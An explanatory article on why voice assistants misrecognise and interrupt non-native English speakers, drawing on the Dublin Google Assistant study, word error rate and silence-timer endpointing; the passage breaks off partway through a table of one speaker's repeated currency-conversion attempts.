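# Non-native English speakers and voice assistants: interruption, misrecognition and the native-speaker default

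## How a voice assistant handles a request, and who speaks to it in a second language

A voice assistant is a commercial product that answers spoken requests or acts on them. The best known are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google's Assistant, and people use them mostly for small jobs such as playing music, setting alarms or checking the weather. Many of the people who speak English to these products learned another language first. Linguists call a person's first language their L1 and a language they learned later an L2. Someone who grew up speaking Mandarin and learned English later is an L2 (or non-native) speaker of English, and someone who grew up with English is an L1 (or native) speaker. These labels don't indicate skill, since an L2 speaker may be a beginner or may have worked in English for forty years.

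Research on people's experience of using voice assistants has drawn almost entirely on native (L1) speakers. In *See what I'm saying?*, Wu, Rough and colleagues (2020) compared L1 and second-language (L2) speakers of English. They asked 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers at a European university to do six small tasks with Google Assistant on a phone and six more on a smart speaker. Pictograms showed the tasks, so participants had to choose their own wording. The researchers then interviewed everyone, the Mandarin speakers in Mandarin. Because the study was small and its L2 speakers all had the same first language, it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

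### The stages of a request

Someone with rice on the stove who wants a reminder in fifteen minutes might say "set an alarm for fifteen". A voice assistant processes this request in seven stages.

1. Wake word. A small program on the device checks incoming sound for a fixed phrase such as "Hey Siri" and starts the assistant when it finds a match. If the speaker's pronunciation lies too far from the stored pattern, nothing happens, and the speaker may give the whole command to a device that is not recording. The Mandarin speakers whom Wu and colleagues interviewed often felt that they struggled to wake the assistant, on the phone and the speaker alike.
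2. Listening. The device records the request. Distance, kitchen noise or a second voice can spoil the recording for any speaker.
3. Endpointing. The system decides that the speaker has finished, largely by watching for silence. If it decides too early, the result is a cut-off, and the request becomes "set an alarm for". If it decides too late, the speaker sits waiting.
4. Recognition. The speech recogniser, also called automatic speech recognition or ASR, turns the sound into text. It may output "fifty".
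5. Interpretation. Software works out from the text what the speaker wants and with which details. "Fifteen" could mean fifteen minutes from now or three in the afternoon, and people who grew up with the 24-hour clock might well mean the second.
6. Action. The assistant passes an instruction to the clock app. This fails if the assistant lacks permission, or if the maker does not offer the function in that language.
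7. Reply. The assistant confirms in synthetic speech, on a screen or both. A quick "alarm set for fifty minutes" is the speaker's chance to catch the mistake, and it is easy to miss in a second language.

Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so an early error affects every later stage. If the assistant stops listening before the speaker has finished, even a perfect recogniser can transcribe only the part of the sentence it received.

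### Word error rate

Engineers usually score recognition by word error rate, or WER. They compare the recogniser's output with a careful human transcript and count the words it replaced (substitutions, *S*), left out (deletions, *D*) and added (insertions, *I*). They then divide by the number of words the person actually spoke, *N*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

"Set an alarm for fifteen" has five words. If the recogniser outputs "fifty" for "fifteen", that is one substitution in five words, a WER of 20%. Four out of five words are right and the alarm is useless. Other outputs with the same score do much less harm, or a different kind of harm:

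| Recogniser's output | Errors | WER | What the cook gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm for fifteen | none | 0% | the right alarm |
| set alarm for fifteen | one deletion | 20% | the right alarm |
| set an alarm for fifty | one substitution | 20% | an alarm 35 minutes late |
| set an alarm for | one deletion | 20% | a question, or nothing |

The same mistake also produces a lower WER in a wordier request. If the cook had said "could you please set an alarm for fifteen", it would have been one error in eight words, or 12.5%, and the rice would still have burnt. WER gives every word the same weight and cannot show whether the request worked. A lower WER does mean fewer wrong words, though, and it is the obvious way to compare a recogniser's accuracy across groups of speakers.

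### Command assistants and voice agents

The older products are command assistants. Software takes the recogniser's text, matches it to one of a fixed set of functions (alarm, music, weather) and fills in the details that function needs. It treats each request largely separately, and a phrasing that the designers did not foresee may not match any function.

A voice agent is a voice assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. It can hold a continuous conversation and carry out tasks. Amazon introduced its voice agent, Alexa+, in Germany in May 2026. Users there can phrase requests more freely, change the subject and talk at length without repeating the wake word, according to *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland* (2026). For L2 speakers, the freer phrasing is probably the biggest of these changes, because they no longer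 have to guess the expected wording.

Some voice agents use a separate recogniser and pass its transcript to the language model. In others, called audio-native, one model processes the sound directly, so recognition and interpretation happen in a single step. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three audio-native agents, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026. All three still needed endpointing, and used voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence, to determine whose turn it was.

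Word error rate is a poor measure of these systems because the agent does not act on a transcript. Ray and colleagues instead measured how many of 278 simulated customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight, each agent completed. They checked whether the company's database was correct afterwards and whether the agent had told the caller what it needed to. With clear, American-accented speech and no background noise, the voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks. GPT-5, a language model, completed 85% working in text. Mishearing was still a problem, so the researchers instructed every agent to have callers spell out names and email addresses letter by letter.

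As of late 2026, the newest versions of the main products are voice agents. Apple has rebuilt Siri as a conversational assistant, Siri AI, which runs on its own foundation models, partly on the device and partly on servers. Apple's announcement (2026) did not specify whether Siri AI works from a transcript or from the sound. Amazon includes Alexa+ in its Prime membership (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Google sells household devices with Gemini for Home, named after the company's language model.

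Command assistants remain in use alongside the agents. iPhones older than the 15 Pro keep the earlier Siri, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, and so do many newer phones set to an unsupported language. Findings from 2020 about command assistants still describe products that people talk to every day, though they may not apply to the agents.

### Why people speak English to an assistant

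The most obvious reason people speak to a voice assistant in a second language is that it does not work in their first. A recent example is Siri AI, which Apple at first offered only on devices set to English. A guide on the website Cult of Mac told readers whose phones ran in another language to add English and make it the primary one. Any regional variety would work, including Indian and Philippine English. Readers could keep their own language's keyboard for typing but had to speak to the assistant in English.

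In October 2026 Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI. In a statement that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Siri AI Adds Languages*, it promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Nicolas (2026) pointed out in *Siri AI* that German was on neither list. Siri AI also doesn't run on iPhones in the European Union, where Apple and the authorities have yet to find what the company calls a path forward. People in Germany can talk to it only on a Mac or Apple's Vision Pro headset, and only in a language other than German.

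Competing products have spread similarly. Alexa+ reached India in September 2026 with support for Hindi and Hinglish, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. Early access in Japan began on 29 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). McNeal (2026) writes in *Google Nest Doorbells suffer mild identity crisis, start speaking with new accents* that Gemini for Home supports up to ten languages, including English, French, German, Spanish and Japanese, and lets users choose the accent of the replies.

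Apple does not offer every feature in every language it supports. Apple Intelligence, the company's wider set of AI features, covers sixteen languages, but an Apple support page marks several of the features as English only, including suggestions in Mail and personalised replies in Messages. Support was also uneven in the previous system. According to Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability*, an iPhone could read text aloud in Polish or Hindi, but Siri's "Richer Language Understanding" was available in only nine languages, which included neither. English came in nine national varieties. A Mandarin speaker in Dublin could select Irish English, but the menu had no option for English spoken with a Mandarin accent.

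Some people would have other reasons to speak to an assistant in a second language even if it fully supported their first. People who share a smart speaker tend to use the language they have in common. At work, calendar entries and project names may all be in English. Some people also practice the language with the assistant, a use that Wu and colleagues found in earlier studies of language learners.

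Bilingual speakers have a further difficulty with products that accept only one language at a time. Adorno (2026) reports in *Siri AI Finally Expands Beyond English* that Siri AI handles several languages when people type but understands only the selected language when they speak. If the phone and Siri are set to different languages, the phone reverts to the older Siri. The restriction interferes with ordinary requests, such as asking a phone set to English to play a Latin song. Hinglish speakers face the same problem because they use Hindi and English words in one utterance, which linguists call code-mixing. According to Adorno, the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini answer in whatever supported language the user speaks. Lack of language support has become a weaker reason for their users to speak English.

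### Accent, fluency, vocabulary and dialect

L2 speakers have trouble with assistants for at least four different reasons, which take effect at different stages of a request, though people often attribute all of the trouble to accent.

Everyone, including native speakers, has an accent, which is a systematic way of pronouncing a language. Accent affects wake-word detection and, above all, speech recognition. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in which syllable is stressed and in the final *n* of "fifteen". A speaker whose first language treats stress differently, or rarely ends a word in a consonant, can leave out both cues. The measured loss of accuracy varies widely with the accent and the recogniser.

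Fluency is how quickly and smoothly someone speaks. Fillers, repetitions, restarts and pauses inside an utterance are disfluencies, and they first matter at endpointing, when the assistant decides whether the speaker has finished. If someone with excellent pronunciation says "set an alarm for" and pauses to find the number, the assistant may stop listening before they say "fifteen". Many other people speak English quickly and without hesitation but have a strong accent. Native speakers who stammer have trouble with fluency but no foreign accent, so research on them helps separate fluency from accent.

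Vocabulary causes problems even before the user speaks. One Mandarin speaker in the study by Wu and colleagues wanted to change the volume but did not know the word "volume", so tried "voice" or "sound" instead. A recogniser can transcribe these words perfectly, but the request will still fail if the software does not connect "voice" with loudness. A language model ought to be better at making that connection than a list of commands.

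A dialect is a variety of a language with its own words, grammar and pronunciation, and its speakers are usually native. In Ireland and Britain, "half three" means 3:30, but a German speaker who carries over the pattern of *halb drei* may use it to mean 2:30. An assistant that takes the phrase to mean 3:30 could recognize every word correctly and still set the German speaker's alarm an hour late. Because this usage comes from another language rather than a native dialect, a remedy for dialect speakers will not necessarily help L2 speakers, or vice versa. For the same reason, results on Black Americans who speak African American English as their first language are evidence about dialect and cannot simply be assumed to hold for L2 speakers.

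### The native-speaker default

Many of these failures could be explained by the native-speaker default, the set of design and testing choices that treat native speakers' pronunciation, pausing and phrasing as the normal case. Whether these choices cause the failures has to be tested, and the answer may differ from stage to stage. If they do, systems trained mostly on native voices would make more errors on other voices at the wake word and at recognition, and adding other voices to the training would narrow the gap. At endpointing, the assistant would allow enough silence for native speakers' pauses but cut off longer ones. At interpretation, an unidiomatic request would fail where an idiomatic one with the same meaning succeeds. At the reply, the assistant would talk at a pace that is comfortable for native listeners but not for others.

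Some findings would count against blaming the assistant's design for L2 speakers' failed requests. Requests might fail equally often for L1 and L2 speakers at some stage because of noise or a poor microphone, or a request might be so unclear that even a patient human listener could not follow it.

Ray and colleagues use only American accents in the "clean" condition of their tests. They add other accents in the "realistic" condition, together with street noise, coughing and lost fragments of audio. This design is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted an easy baseline and also tested accents separately, but it still groups unfamiliar accents with problems that can occur on a phone call.

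## Composing a spoken command in a second language

Some of the trouble L2 speakers have with an assistant starts before the first of its seven stages, as they compose the request. They have to find the words and build the sentence, often while the device is already listening.

### From an idea to a spoken sentence

Psycholinguists usually describe speaking as a series of steps. *Investigating lexical knowledge and lexical processing* draws on a widely used account by Willem Levelt. Someone who wants to know what 32 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit first decides what to say, which Levelt calls conceptualisation. Then they retrieve words and fit them into a grammatical frame ("convert", for instance, needs an object and usually a "to"). Next they work out the form and sound of each word, and finally they move their lips and tongue to say it. Judit Kormos's model of speech production, which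 *Exploring how L2 utterance fluency relates to cognitive fluency* applies to second-language speakers, also includes monitoring, in which speakers check their own speech and correct mistakes.

The psychologist Norman Segalowitz called these steps "fluency vulnerability points", because difficulty at any of them can surface as a silence, a filler or a stretched syllable. Someone who goes quiet after "convert thirty-two" may have forgotten what the other scale is called or may be unsure how to pronounce it, and the assistant receives the same silence either way.

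Native speakers perform most of these steps automatically, but in a second language (L2) the steps take attention, and more of it at lower proficiency. L2 speakers know fewer words and retrieve them more slowly. According to *Graph structure analysis of speech production among second language learners*, words from the stronger first language also become active and compete with the English ones, so a Mandarin speaker trying to recall "Mozart" may come up with *Mòzhātè* instead. Beginners have the hardest time because they have to search for words, grammar and sounds at once while keeping up with a conversation.

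*On the temporal and functional origin of L2 disadvantages in speech production*, by Runnqvist, Strijkers and colleagues, reviews three explanations for the delay. Bilingual people divide their speaking between two languages, so they use each word less often, which may leave a weaker link between its meaning and its sound. They may also spend effort holding back the language they are not using. Or the delay may arise after they have chosen a word, while they prepare to say it. The review concluded that every stage of speech production is probably slower in a second language, but found no consensus on the cause.

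In *Delayed picture naming in the first and second language* (2020), Dutch speakers with weaker English named pictures in both languages. They were slower in English when they had to answer at once, but not when they had to wait before answering, so most of the delay probably lies in finding and preparing the word rather than in starting to say it. If that holds for whole sentences, L2 speakers could avoid some hesitation by working out a command before they say the wake word. But they would then have to remember the sentence while saying it, which is harder than remembering the name of one picture.

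Slow speech is also partly a personal trait. Bradlow, Kim and Blasingame (2017), in *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production*, compared 86 bilinguals from ten language backgrounds with 27 monolingual English speakers. The bilinguals spoke English more slowly than the monolinguals, and more slowly than they spoke their first language. But those who were slow in their first language also tended to be slow in English. An assistant that estimated proficiency from speaking rate alone would therefore misjudge some people.

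Where a speaker hesitates also matters. Ram, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual Speakers Exhibit Cognitive Fatigue*, analysed more than 20 hours of research talks and found that bilingual speakers tended to use a filler or correct themselves just after a difficult word. In a command, that can easily be mid-sentence. A human listener would usually wait or offer the missing word. The assistants studied most closely with L2 speakers did neither very well.

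### The Dublin experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from a single experiment at University College Dublin, which produced three papers. The first, by Wu and colleagues, reported the interviews. *Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction* (Wu, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) measured how hard participants found the tasks and what words they used. *Comparing Command Construction in Native and Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction* (Wu, Porcheron and colleagues, 2022) later examined selected exchanges from the recordings in detail. Because all three papers describe the same people on the same day, agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between three separate studies.

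The 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers were university students and staff. The Mandarin speakers rated their own English an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 (not at all proficient) to 7 (extremely proficient). Twenty-five of the 32 had used a voice assistant, but only three used one often.

Participants used Google Assistant on both a Moto G6 phone and a Google Home Mini, a smart speaker without a screen, and the researchers varied which came first. The six tasks on each device were to play music, set an alarm, convert a value, ask the time in another city, change the volume and ask about the weather. Participants decided when they had finished a task or would give up on it. Interviews of about 20 minutes followed.

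Before starting on the pictograms, participants wrote down what they would say for a set of practice pictures so that an experimenter could check that they understood them. The tasks were still not equally hard for everyone. One picture showed a temperature of 32°C to be converted to °F. Most native speakers would read "F" as "Fahrenheit" without thinking, but an L2 speaker might understand the picture and not know the word.

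### Whose limits people planned around

Both groups planned their commands, but for different reasons. The native speakers mostly described adapting to the assistant. They kept commands short and clear and looked for the simplest wording, and one spoke of using "proper English". The Mandarin speakers were concerned with their own English. They worried about pronunciation and chose words they knew. One said they spelled out words they didn't know, which the devices could not understand. Names of people and places were particularly difficult.

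The Mandarin speakers also tended to blame themselves for failures. Wu and colleagues suggest this could lead such speakers to give up on assistants sooner, which is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it.

Mandarin speakers and native English speakers had almost opposite opinions about the assistant's timing. Mandarin speakers said it didn't give them enough time to think. It reset or answered a half-finished request, and they had to start again with the wake word. "The command I said before is wasted," one of them said. Native speakers using the same assistant found it slow. "It can't keep up with me," one complained, and others were unsure whether it was working.

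The complaints only partly fit the idea of a native-speaker default. If the designers had set the waiting time purely to please native speakers, they would presumably have made it shorter. A single fixed wait could be too long for people who know what to say and too short for people still looking for a word. Some of the delay that native speakers noticed may also have been processing time, which a shorter wait would not remove.

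### Phone or smart speaker

Twelve of the 16 native speakers preferred the smart speaker and four the phone. Among the Mandarin speakers, ten preferred the phone, four preferred the smart speaker and two had no preference. Leaving out those two, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (χ² = 4.74, *p* < 0.05). If one more Mandarin speaker had picked the smart speaker instead of the phone, the difference would not have been significant on the same test.

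The reasons people gave are more convincing than the test. Google Assistant on the phone displayed its transcript of each command, so Mandarin speakers could see which word it had misrecognised, or be relieved that it had understood a word they thought they had mispronounced. With the smart speaker, one said, "you never know which words you have the pronunciation issues with". The phone also displayed answers. Several Mandarin speakers found reading English easier than listening to it, and they could look again at anything they had missed.

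Native speakers had less use for the screen. Some disliked getting a list of web pages because they wanted an answer and could have searched for the pages themselves. Native speakers also wanted the assistant to understand colloquial English better. The Mandarin speakers wanted help with missing words and a way to correct one word without repeating the whole request.

### More effort, similar word counts

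After using each device, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each item has 20 points, and Wu and colleagues added them up for a total between 0 and 120. The averages were 27.0 for native speakers and 42.0 for Mandarin speakers. (The paper's table, which leaves out the most extreme scores, has 27.5 and 43.2.) The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .002).

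The researchers had also expected L2 speakers to need more commands, to use fewer words in each and to draw on a smaller vocabulary. They measured vocabulary with Guiraud's index, which divides the number of different words (*V*) by the square root of the total number of words (*N*):

$$G = \frac{V}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Longer texts repeat more words, and the square root compensates for this. A higher score means a more varied vocabulary. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups.

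| Measure | Native English speakers | Native Mandarin speakers | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–120, trimmed averages) | 27.5 | 43.2 | yes |
| Commands per task | 2.29 | 2.07 | no |
| Words per command | 8.32 | 7.42 | no |
| Guiraud's index per task | 2.60 | 2.50 | no |

The researchers also checked how much people changed their words between attempts at the same task. Again they found no significant difference.

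The Mandarin speakers preferred the phone, but the type of device had no significant effect on workload. The Mandarin speakers' average workload was 47.0 on the smart speaker and 40.6 on the phone, consistent with that preference, while native speakers' averages were nearly level. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of that size. Or the phone may have been more reassuring without reducing workload.

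### What the recordings add

Conversation analysts transcribe speech in detail, including hesitations, restarts, asides and pauses timed to a tenth of a second, and then examine short passages closely. For the Dublin recordings, they worked from the audio rather than Google's own transcript, which would have shown only the recogniser's interpretation of each command.

Much of what Wu and colleagues found applied to both native and non-native speakers. A native speaker asking for the time in Bilbao muttered that they couldn't pronounce the name, paused before it and broke it in two, but the assistant still gave the right answer. A Mandarin speaker asking about Helsinki stopped partway, restarted the question and also got the right answer. When the assistant didn't respond as expected, people in both groups repeated themselves, often more slowly and loudly.

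Other behaviour appeared only among the Mandarin speakers, much of it during the temperature conversion, because many of them could not recall the word "Fahrenheit". One asked how "thirty two celsius degree" would "count in other way", received web results, and tried again with a different pronunciation of "Celsius", although the missing word was probably the bigger problem. Another asked the device to change the temperature to "another form". When that failed, they began "change the form of the", paused, apologised quietly to the researcher and hesitated again. The device then read out an irrelevant dictionary definition.

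Some participants rehearsed. After one failed attempt, a Mandarin speaker murmured "convert" and then "Fahrenheit" twice before waking the assistant again. The new command included the missing word, "Fahrenheit", correctly pronounced, but it still failed, possibly because it also still contained "centis degree".

Code-mixing occurred both within and between commands. The person who asked for Mozart hesitated, then used the Mandarin form of his name, and got information on the screen but no music. Another person, while asking the assistant to turn down the volume, muttered "what's that" in Mandarin, then finished the request with "voce", apparently meaning "voice". A recogniser set to English might treat a muttered aside like this as part of the command.

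A Mandarin speaker asked "what weather in the next weekend?" four times in almost the same words. Wu and colleagues see this as a lack of flexibility, since someone with little English may not know another way to phrase the question. On the last attempt the speaker corrected the grammar to "what's the weather" and still got only search results, so grammar probably doesn't explain all of the failures.

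One participant split the temperature problem into smaller questions. They told the assistant that there were two systems for describing temperature and that one was "degree", then asked about the other. The assistant read out a passage naming both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The participant then tested the word "temperature" by asking for the temperature in Dublin, which worked. But their final request, to change 32 degrees to "another system", failed. They may not have caught the word "Fahrenheit" in the long spoken answer, or may not have felt able to say it.

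The recordings also suggest that Mandarin speakers blamed their pronunciation too readily. Google Assistant played Katy Perry for one participant who asked for "katty porry". When another asked the smart speaker for "kanty perry", it replied that it could not play the song there but could on another device. The participant asked again, stressing the name more carefully, although the reply had nothing to do with pronunciation. The second request worked, which probably strengthened the belief that pronunciation had been the problem. A third participant misspelled Bilbao when asking how to pronounce it, and the device eventually offered "cil bao", which the participant then practised.

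Wu and colleagues also report longer pauses among the Mandarin speakers, and the assistant repeatedly answered one of them partway through a currency conversion request. The researchers chose passages to illustrate each kind of behaviour and did not count how often it occurred, so their analysis does not show how much longer the pauses were on average, or how many of the 16 people rehearsed. The contrast with native speakers also depends on the tasks, because the native speakers knew nearly all the words they needed. They might also have rehearsed if they had been given an unfamiliar unit to convert.

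### Why the word counts missed the effort

The Mandarin speakers reported far more work than the native speakers, yet the number and variety of their words were similar. A fairly simple explanation, based on the recordings, is that word counts don't measure how long a command takes to produce or how carefully someone pronounces it. A command has the same word count whether someone produces it in three seconds or spends fifteen searching for words and silently practicing.

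Struggling to find a word can even raise a speaker's score on Guiraud's index. "Convert thirty-two Celsius to Fahrenheit" has six words, all different, and scores 6/√6, or about 2.4. "How's thirty-two Celsius degree count in other way" has nine, also all different, and scores 9/√9, or 3.0. The second sentence appears richer because its speaker was talking around a missing word.

Wu and colleagues offer further explanations. Short commands for simple tasks leave any speaker little room to vary vocabulary, and each command must start with the same wake phrase. The Mandarin speakers attended an English-speaking university, so their English may have been good enough for these tasks. They may also have adapted mainly by changing their pronunciation. Part of their effort probably went into understanding the replies, because L2 listeners find synthetic speech harder to follow than native listeners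 do.

The analysis also left out failed tasks, which may matter more than any of those explanations. Participants completed 315 of the 384 tasks (82%). If someone gave up because they couldn't find the word "Fahrenheit", that attempt was excluded from the comparison of word counts, but the effort and frustration would still have counted toward their workload score. The groups probably differ most on these failed tasks.

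The groups may still have differed, even though the difference was not statistically significant. For the number of commands per task on the smart speaker, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 1.1 fewer for Mandarin speakers to about 0.3 more. The researchers had predicted that Mandarin speakers would need many more commands than native speakers. They probably did not, and they may have needed somewhat fewer.

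The workload score is also imperfect because it includes people's ratings of their own performance and frustration. Participants who blamed themselves for failures could have scored higher even if they worked no harder. No one did the tasks in Mandarin. Comparing the same people in both languages would show how much of the gap came from speaking English rather than, say, a different way of using rating scales.

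Speaking a second language is demanding even when no voice assistant is involved. In *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (2026), L2 speakers worked on tasks with native speakers, and some used an AI tool that helped them to speak. Average workload was 3.63 with the tool and 4.29 without it. The reduction was significant among people with below-average English but not among the more proficient, though some of these groups were very small. The listeners were people, so the study doesn't show how much a voice assistant adds to the workload. The results do suggest that help with producing the language reduces workload, mostly for those with the least English.

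Success rates, like word counts, can hide effort. Shih gives a small example in *Alexa, Please Understand Me*, in which a few colleagues at the University of Southern California's libraries searched the library catalogue through Alexa. Native speakers succeeded 75% of the time and non-native speakers 73%, but nobody recorded how long either group spent preparing what to say.

### Questionnaires about Google Home

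Two earlier studies pointed to the role of effort and proficiency. In one of them, *Investigating differences between native english and non-native english speakers*, Pyae and Scifleet (2018) compared the two groups' experience of Google Home. According to Shih's summary, native speakers were more positive and found it easier to use, friendlier and more useful. Non-native speakers reported more usability problems.

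Pyae and Scifleet (2019), in *Investigating the Role of User's English Language Proficiency*, looked at differences among L2 speakers and found that those with better English had a better experience. This link is useful because the Dublin participants were too similar to show one. Wu and colleagues relate that the study's L2 speakers enjoyed using the device but put considerable effort into planning what to say, and were frustrated when they had to rephrase commands. However, questionnaires of this kind only record opinions. They cannot separate trouble composing a command from trouble with the recogniser, since both leave the user with a request that did not work.

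Composing a command in a second language can be enjoyable even when it takes effort. In *Investigating college EFL learners' perceptions* (2023), 29 college students of English spent an hour trying out commands with Google Assistant. They enjoyed it and considered it an inspiring way to learn. Searching for a word is part of the exercise for a language learner, but someone who only wants to turn the music down gets nothing out of it.

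### How far the findings carry

All the L2 speakers in the Dublin study had Mandarin as their first language. Wu and colleagues expect that a Dutch speaker might need less time to put a command together, because Dutch is closer to English in vocabulary and grammar. The participants also lived and studied in an English-speaking country, and people with less exposure to English would probably have more difficulty.

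The laboratory setting could have biased the results in either direction. It was quiet, and participants had no children or cooking to attend to, but a researcher was present and the microphone was on, which may have made nervous speakers more hesitant. At home, people can also reuse a command that worked before. The Dublin participants had to compose a new one for nearly every picture, so the results apply more to unfamiliar requests than to routine ones such as setting a daily alarm.

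There seems to be no direct replication from 2024 to 2026 in which native and non-native speakers do the same everyday tasks on a current voice agent. Newer research mostly concerns language teaching. *The impact of intelligent personal assistants* (2024) found that on-screen text and graphics, combined with narration, were crucial to adolescent learners' success with an assistant. This agrees with the Dublin participants' preference for the phone, though the learners were younger and had a different purpose. In *Form-focused corrections to learner-initiated tasks in ChatGPT EFL speaking practice*, Huang and Hu (2026) used conversation analysis to study how ChatGPT corrected Chinese university students' English during role-play and how the students responded.

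*When ChatGPT gets it wrong* (2026) is probably the closest recent work. It recorded more than 12 hours of spoken role-play between ChatGPT-4 and 30 Korean learners at three levels of English, and examines how the learners correct ChatGPT when it misunderstands them. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't establish which difficulties are specific to a second language.

Some of the Dublin results would probably be quite different with current language models. A current voice agent should have little trouble understanding someone who asks for 32 degrees Celsius "in other way", so a missing word no longer has to make a request fail. The speaker still has to produce a sentence in real time, though. Freer conversation may also mean composing longer turns and following longer answers, and Wu and colleagues thought that native and non-native speakers might differ more starkly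 in open-ended talk than with the short commands in their study.

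## Why assistants interrupt speakers who pause

Someone watching a friend search for a word can usually tell that more is coming. An assistant has only the sound, and the simplest method of endpointing, or detecting when a speaker has finished, is to time the silence. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that many voice agents still do this, although some now combine the timer with other cues.

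### How a silence timer works

Voice activity detection checks the incoming sound for speech many times a second. When speech stops, a timer starts, and new speech resets it to zero. If the timer reaches a fixed threshold, the assistant treats the speaker's turn as finished and acts on what it has recorded.

For a threshold *T* and pauses *p*₁ to *p*ₙ inside a request, the rule is:

$$\text{cut-off if } \max(p_1,\dots,p_n) > T, \qquad \text{delay after the last word} = T$$

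Only the longest pause determines whether there is a cut-off. The delay affects everybody after every request, including people who never hesitate.

Suppose the cook says "set an alarm for", takes 0.7 seconds to find the number, says "fifteen", pauses for 1.3 seconds and adds "minutes from now".

| Threshold | What the assistant acts on | Wait after the last word, for someone who doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
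| 0.5 s | set an alarm for | 0.5 s |
| 1 s | set an alarm for fifteen | 1 s |
| 2 s | set an alarm for fifteen minutes from now | 2 s |

The one-second threshold arguably gives the worst result, because "Set an alarm for fifteen" sounds finished and could produce an alarm for three in the afternoon. If the assistant hears only "Set an alarm for", the request is obviously incomplete, so it may ask for the time.

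An assistant that waits for two seconds of silence gets the request right, but that is a long time to wait for every answer. People usually reply to each other within about 200 milliseconds, according to *Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The article put the usual threshold in assistants at 700 to 1,000 milliseconds of silence.

A simple timer treats "um" as speech, so saying it restarts the count. If the cook says "um" in the middle of the 1.3-second pause, the silences on either side are each shorter than one second, and the one-second timer lets the request continue. A speaker who stays silent while searching for the same word gets cut off.

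Bayrak and colleagues measured pauses in six unscripted video calls between Turkish speakers. Of 633 pauses inside a turn, 297 lasted longer than half a second, so an assistant that replied after half a second of silence would have interrupted the speaker at 47% of them. To interrupt at no more than 10%, it would have had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn.

An interruption rate per pause understates the rate per request. If a timer interrupts a share *q* of pauses and a request contains *n* of them, the chance of at least one cut-off is

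$$1-(1-q)^n$$

assuming that the pauses are independent. With *q* at 10% and three pauses, that comes to 27%. People who pause more often therefore lose more requests even if their pauses are no longer than anyone else's.

### The SRI test of 2014

An assistant's ordinary recordings don't show how long people would have paused, because each recording stops once the silence reaches the threshold. *Computationally-Efficient Endpointing Features for Natural Spoken Interaction with Personal-Assistant Systems* (Arsikere, Shriberg and Ozertem, 2014), a study from the research institute SRI, avoided this problem by using a recogniser that waited far longer than usual. Its recordings of reminders, calendar entries, messages and searches showed that people often paused before they had finished.

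A standard 500-millisecond threshold gave a cut-off rate of 36% on these recordings. The study's abstract gives the rate for the whole collection and does not specify whether it is a percentage of requests or of pauses. The difference is considerable, since a 36% chance of interruption at each pause would give a request with two pauses a 59% chance of being cut off.

In a follow-up paper, *Enhanced End-of-Turn Detection for Speech to a Personal Assistant*, Arsikere, Shriberg and Ozertem (2015) attributed such pauses to cognitive load, because people speak to an assistant while still working out what they want. Native speakers have this difficulty too. The 36% figure is also out of date, since its 500-millisecond threshold is shorter than the range Stanford HAI reported for assistants in 2022.

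### How long second-language speakers pause

Second-language speakers pause more often and for longer than native speakers, both silently and with fillers, according to earlier research that Wu and colleagues summarise. English and Spanish speakers both hesitate more when they switch to the other language.

It is harder to say how much longer the pauses are, because fluency researchers differ on how long a silence must be to count as a pause. *Choosing a threshold for silent pauses to measure second language fluency* found minimums ranging from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. A low minimum reduces the average by including many gaps too short for any assistant to act on. A one-second minimum excludes every pause that a half-second timer would interrupt but a one-second timer would not.

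Whether an assistant cuts a speaker off depends on the longest pause in the request, so even a well-measured average pause length would not be enough to set a threshold. The useful figure would be the share of L2 requests containing a pause longer than half a second, one second and so on. There seem to be no published figures on this for spoken commands, or on how often L2 speakers use fillers in them.

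In the Dublin recordings, one Mandarin speaker paused for 0.7 seconds between "what's the time now in" and "Bilbao". Another, asking for a lower volume, paused for 1.0 seconds after "please" and 1.3 seconds after "turn down", then muttered a question in Mandarin. A third, asking to change 32 degrees to another system, paused for 0.8 seconds after "to" and 0.9 seconds after "another".

Most of these pauses come just before the word the speaker was unsure of, where the sentence is clearly unfinished. In the excerpts from native speakers, the pauses inside a command were mostly too short for Wu and colleagues to time. But a few chosen excerpts can't establish a typical pause length for either group.

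### Seven attempts at one currency conversion

In the clearest case of repeated interruption, a Mandarin speaker tried to convert 5,435 euros into dollars on the phone. The table shows what the speaker said after the wake phrase in each attempt. Figures in brackets are pauses in seconds, and a dash marks the point where the speaker broke off and the assistant answered.

| Attempt | What the speaker said | Last timed pause before the answer | Answer |
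|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | how much does (0.2) five (0.5) thou (0.9) 5,400 – | 0.9 s | web results |
| 2 | how much is 500 (1.8) hey google | 1.8 s | web results |
| 3 | how much is (0.4) 5,400 (1.0) three, thirty-five – | 1.0 s | web results |
| 4 | how much is 5,435 euro | none | an amount in pounds |
| 5 | how much is four (0.3) five hun – | 0.3 s | web results |
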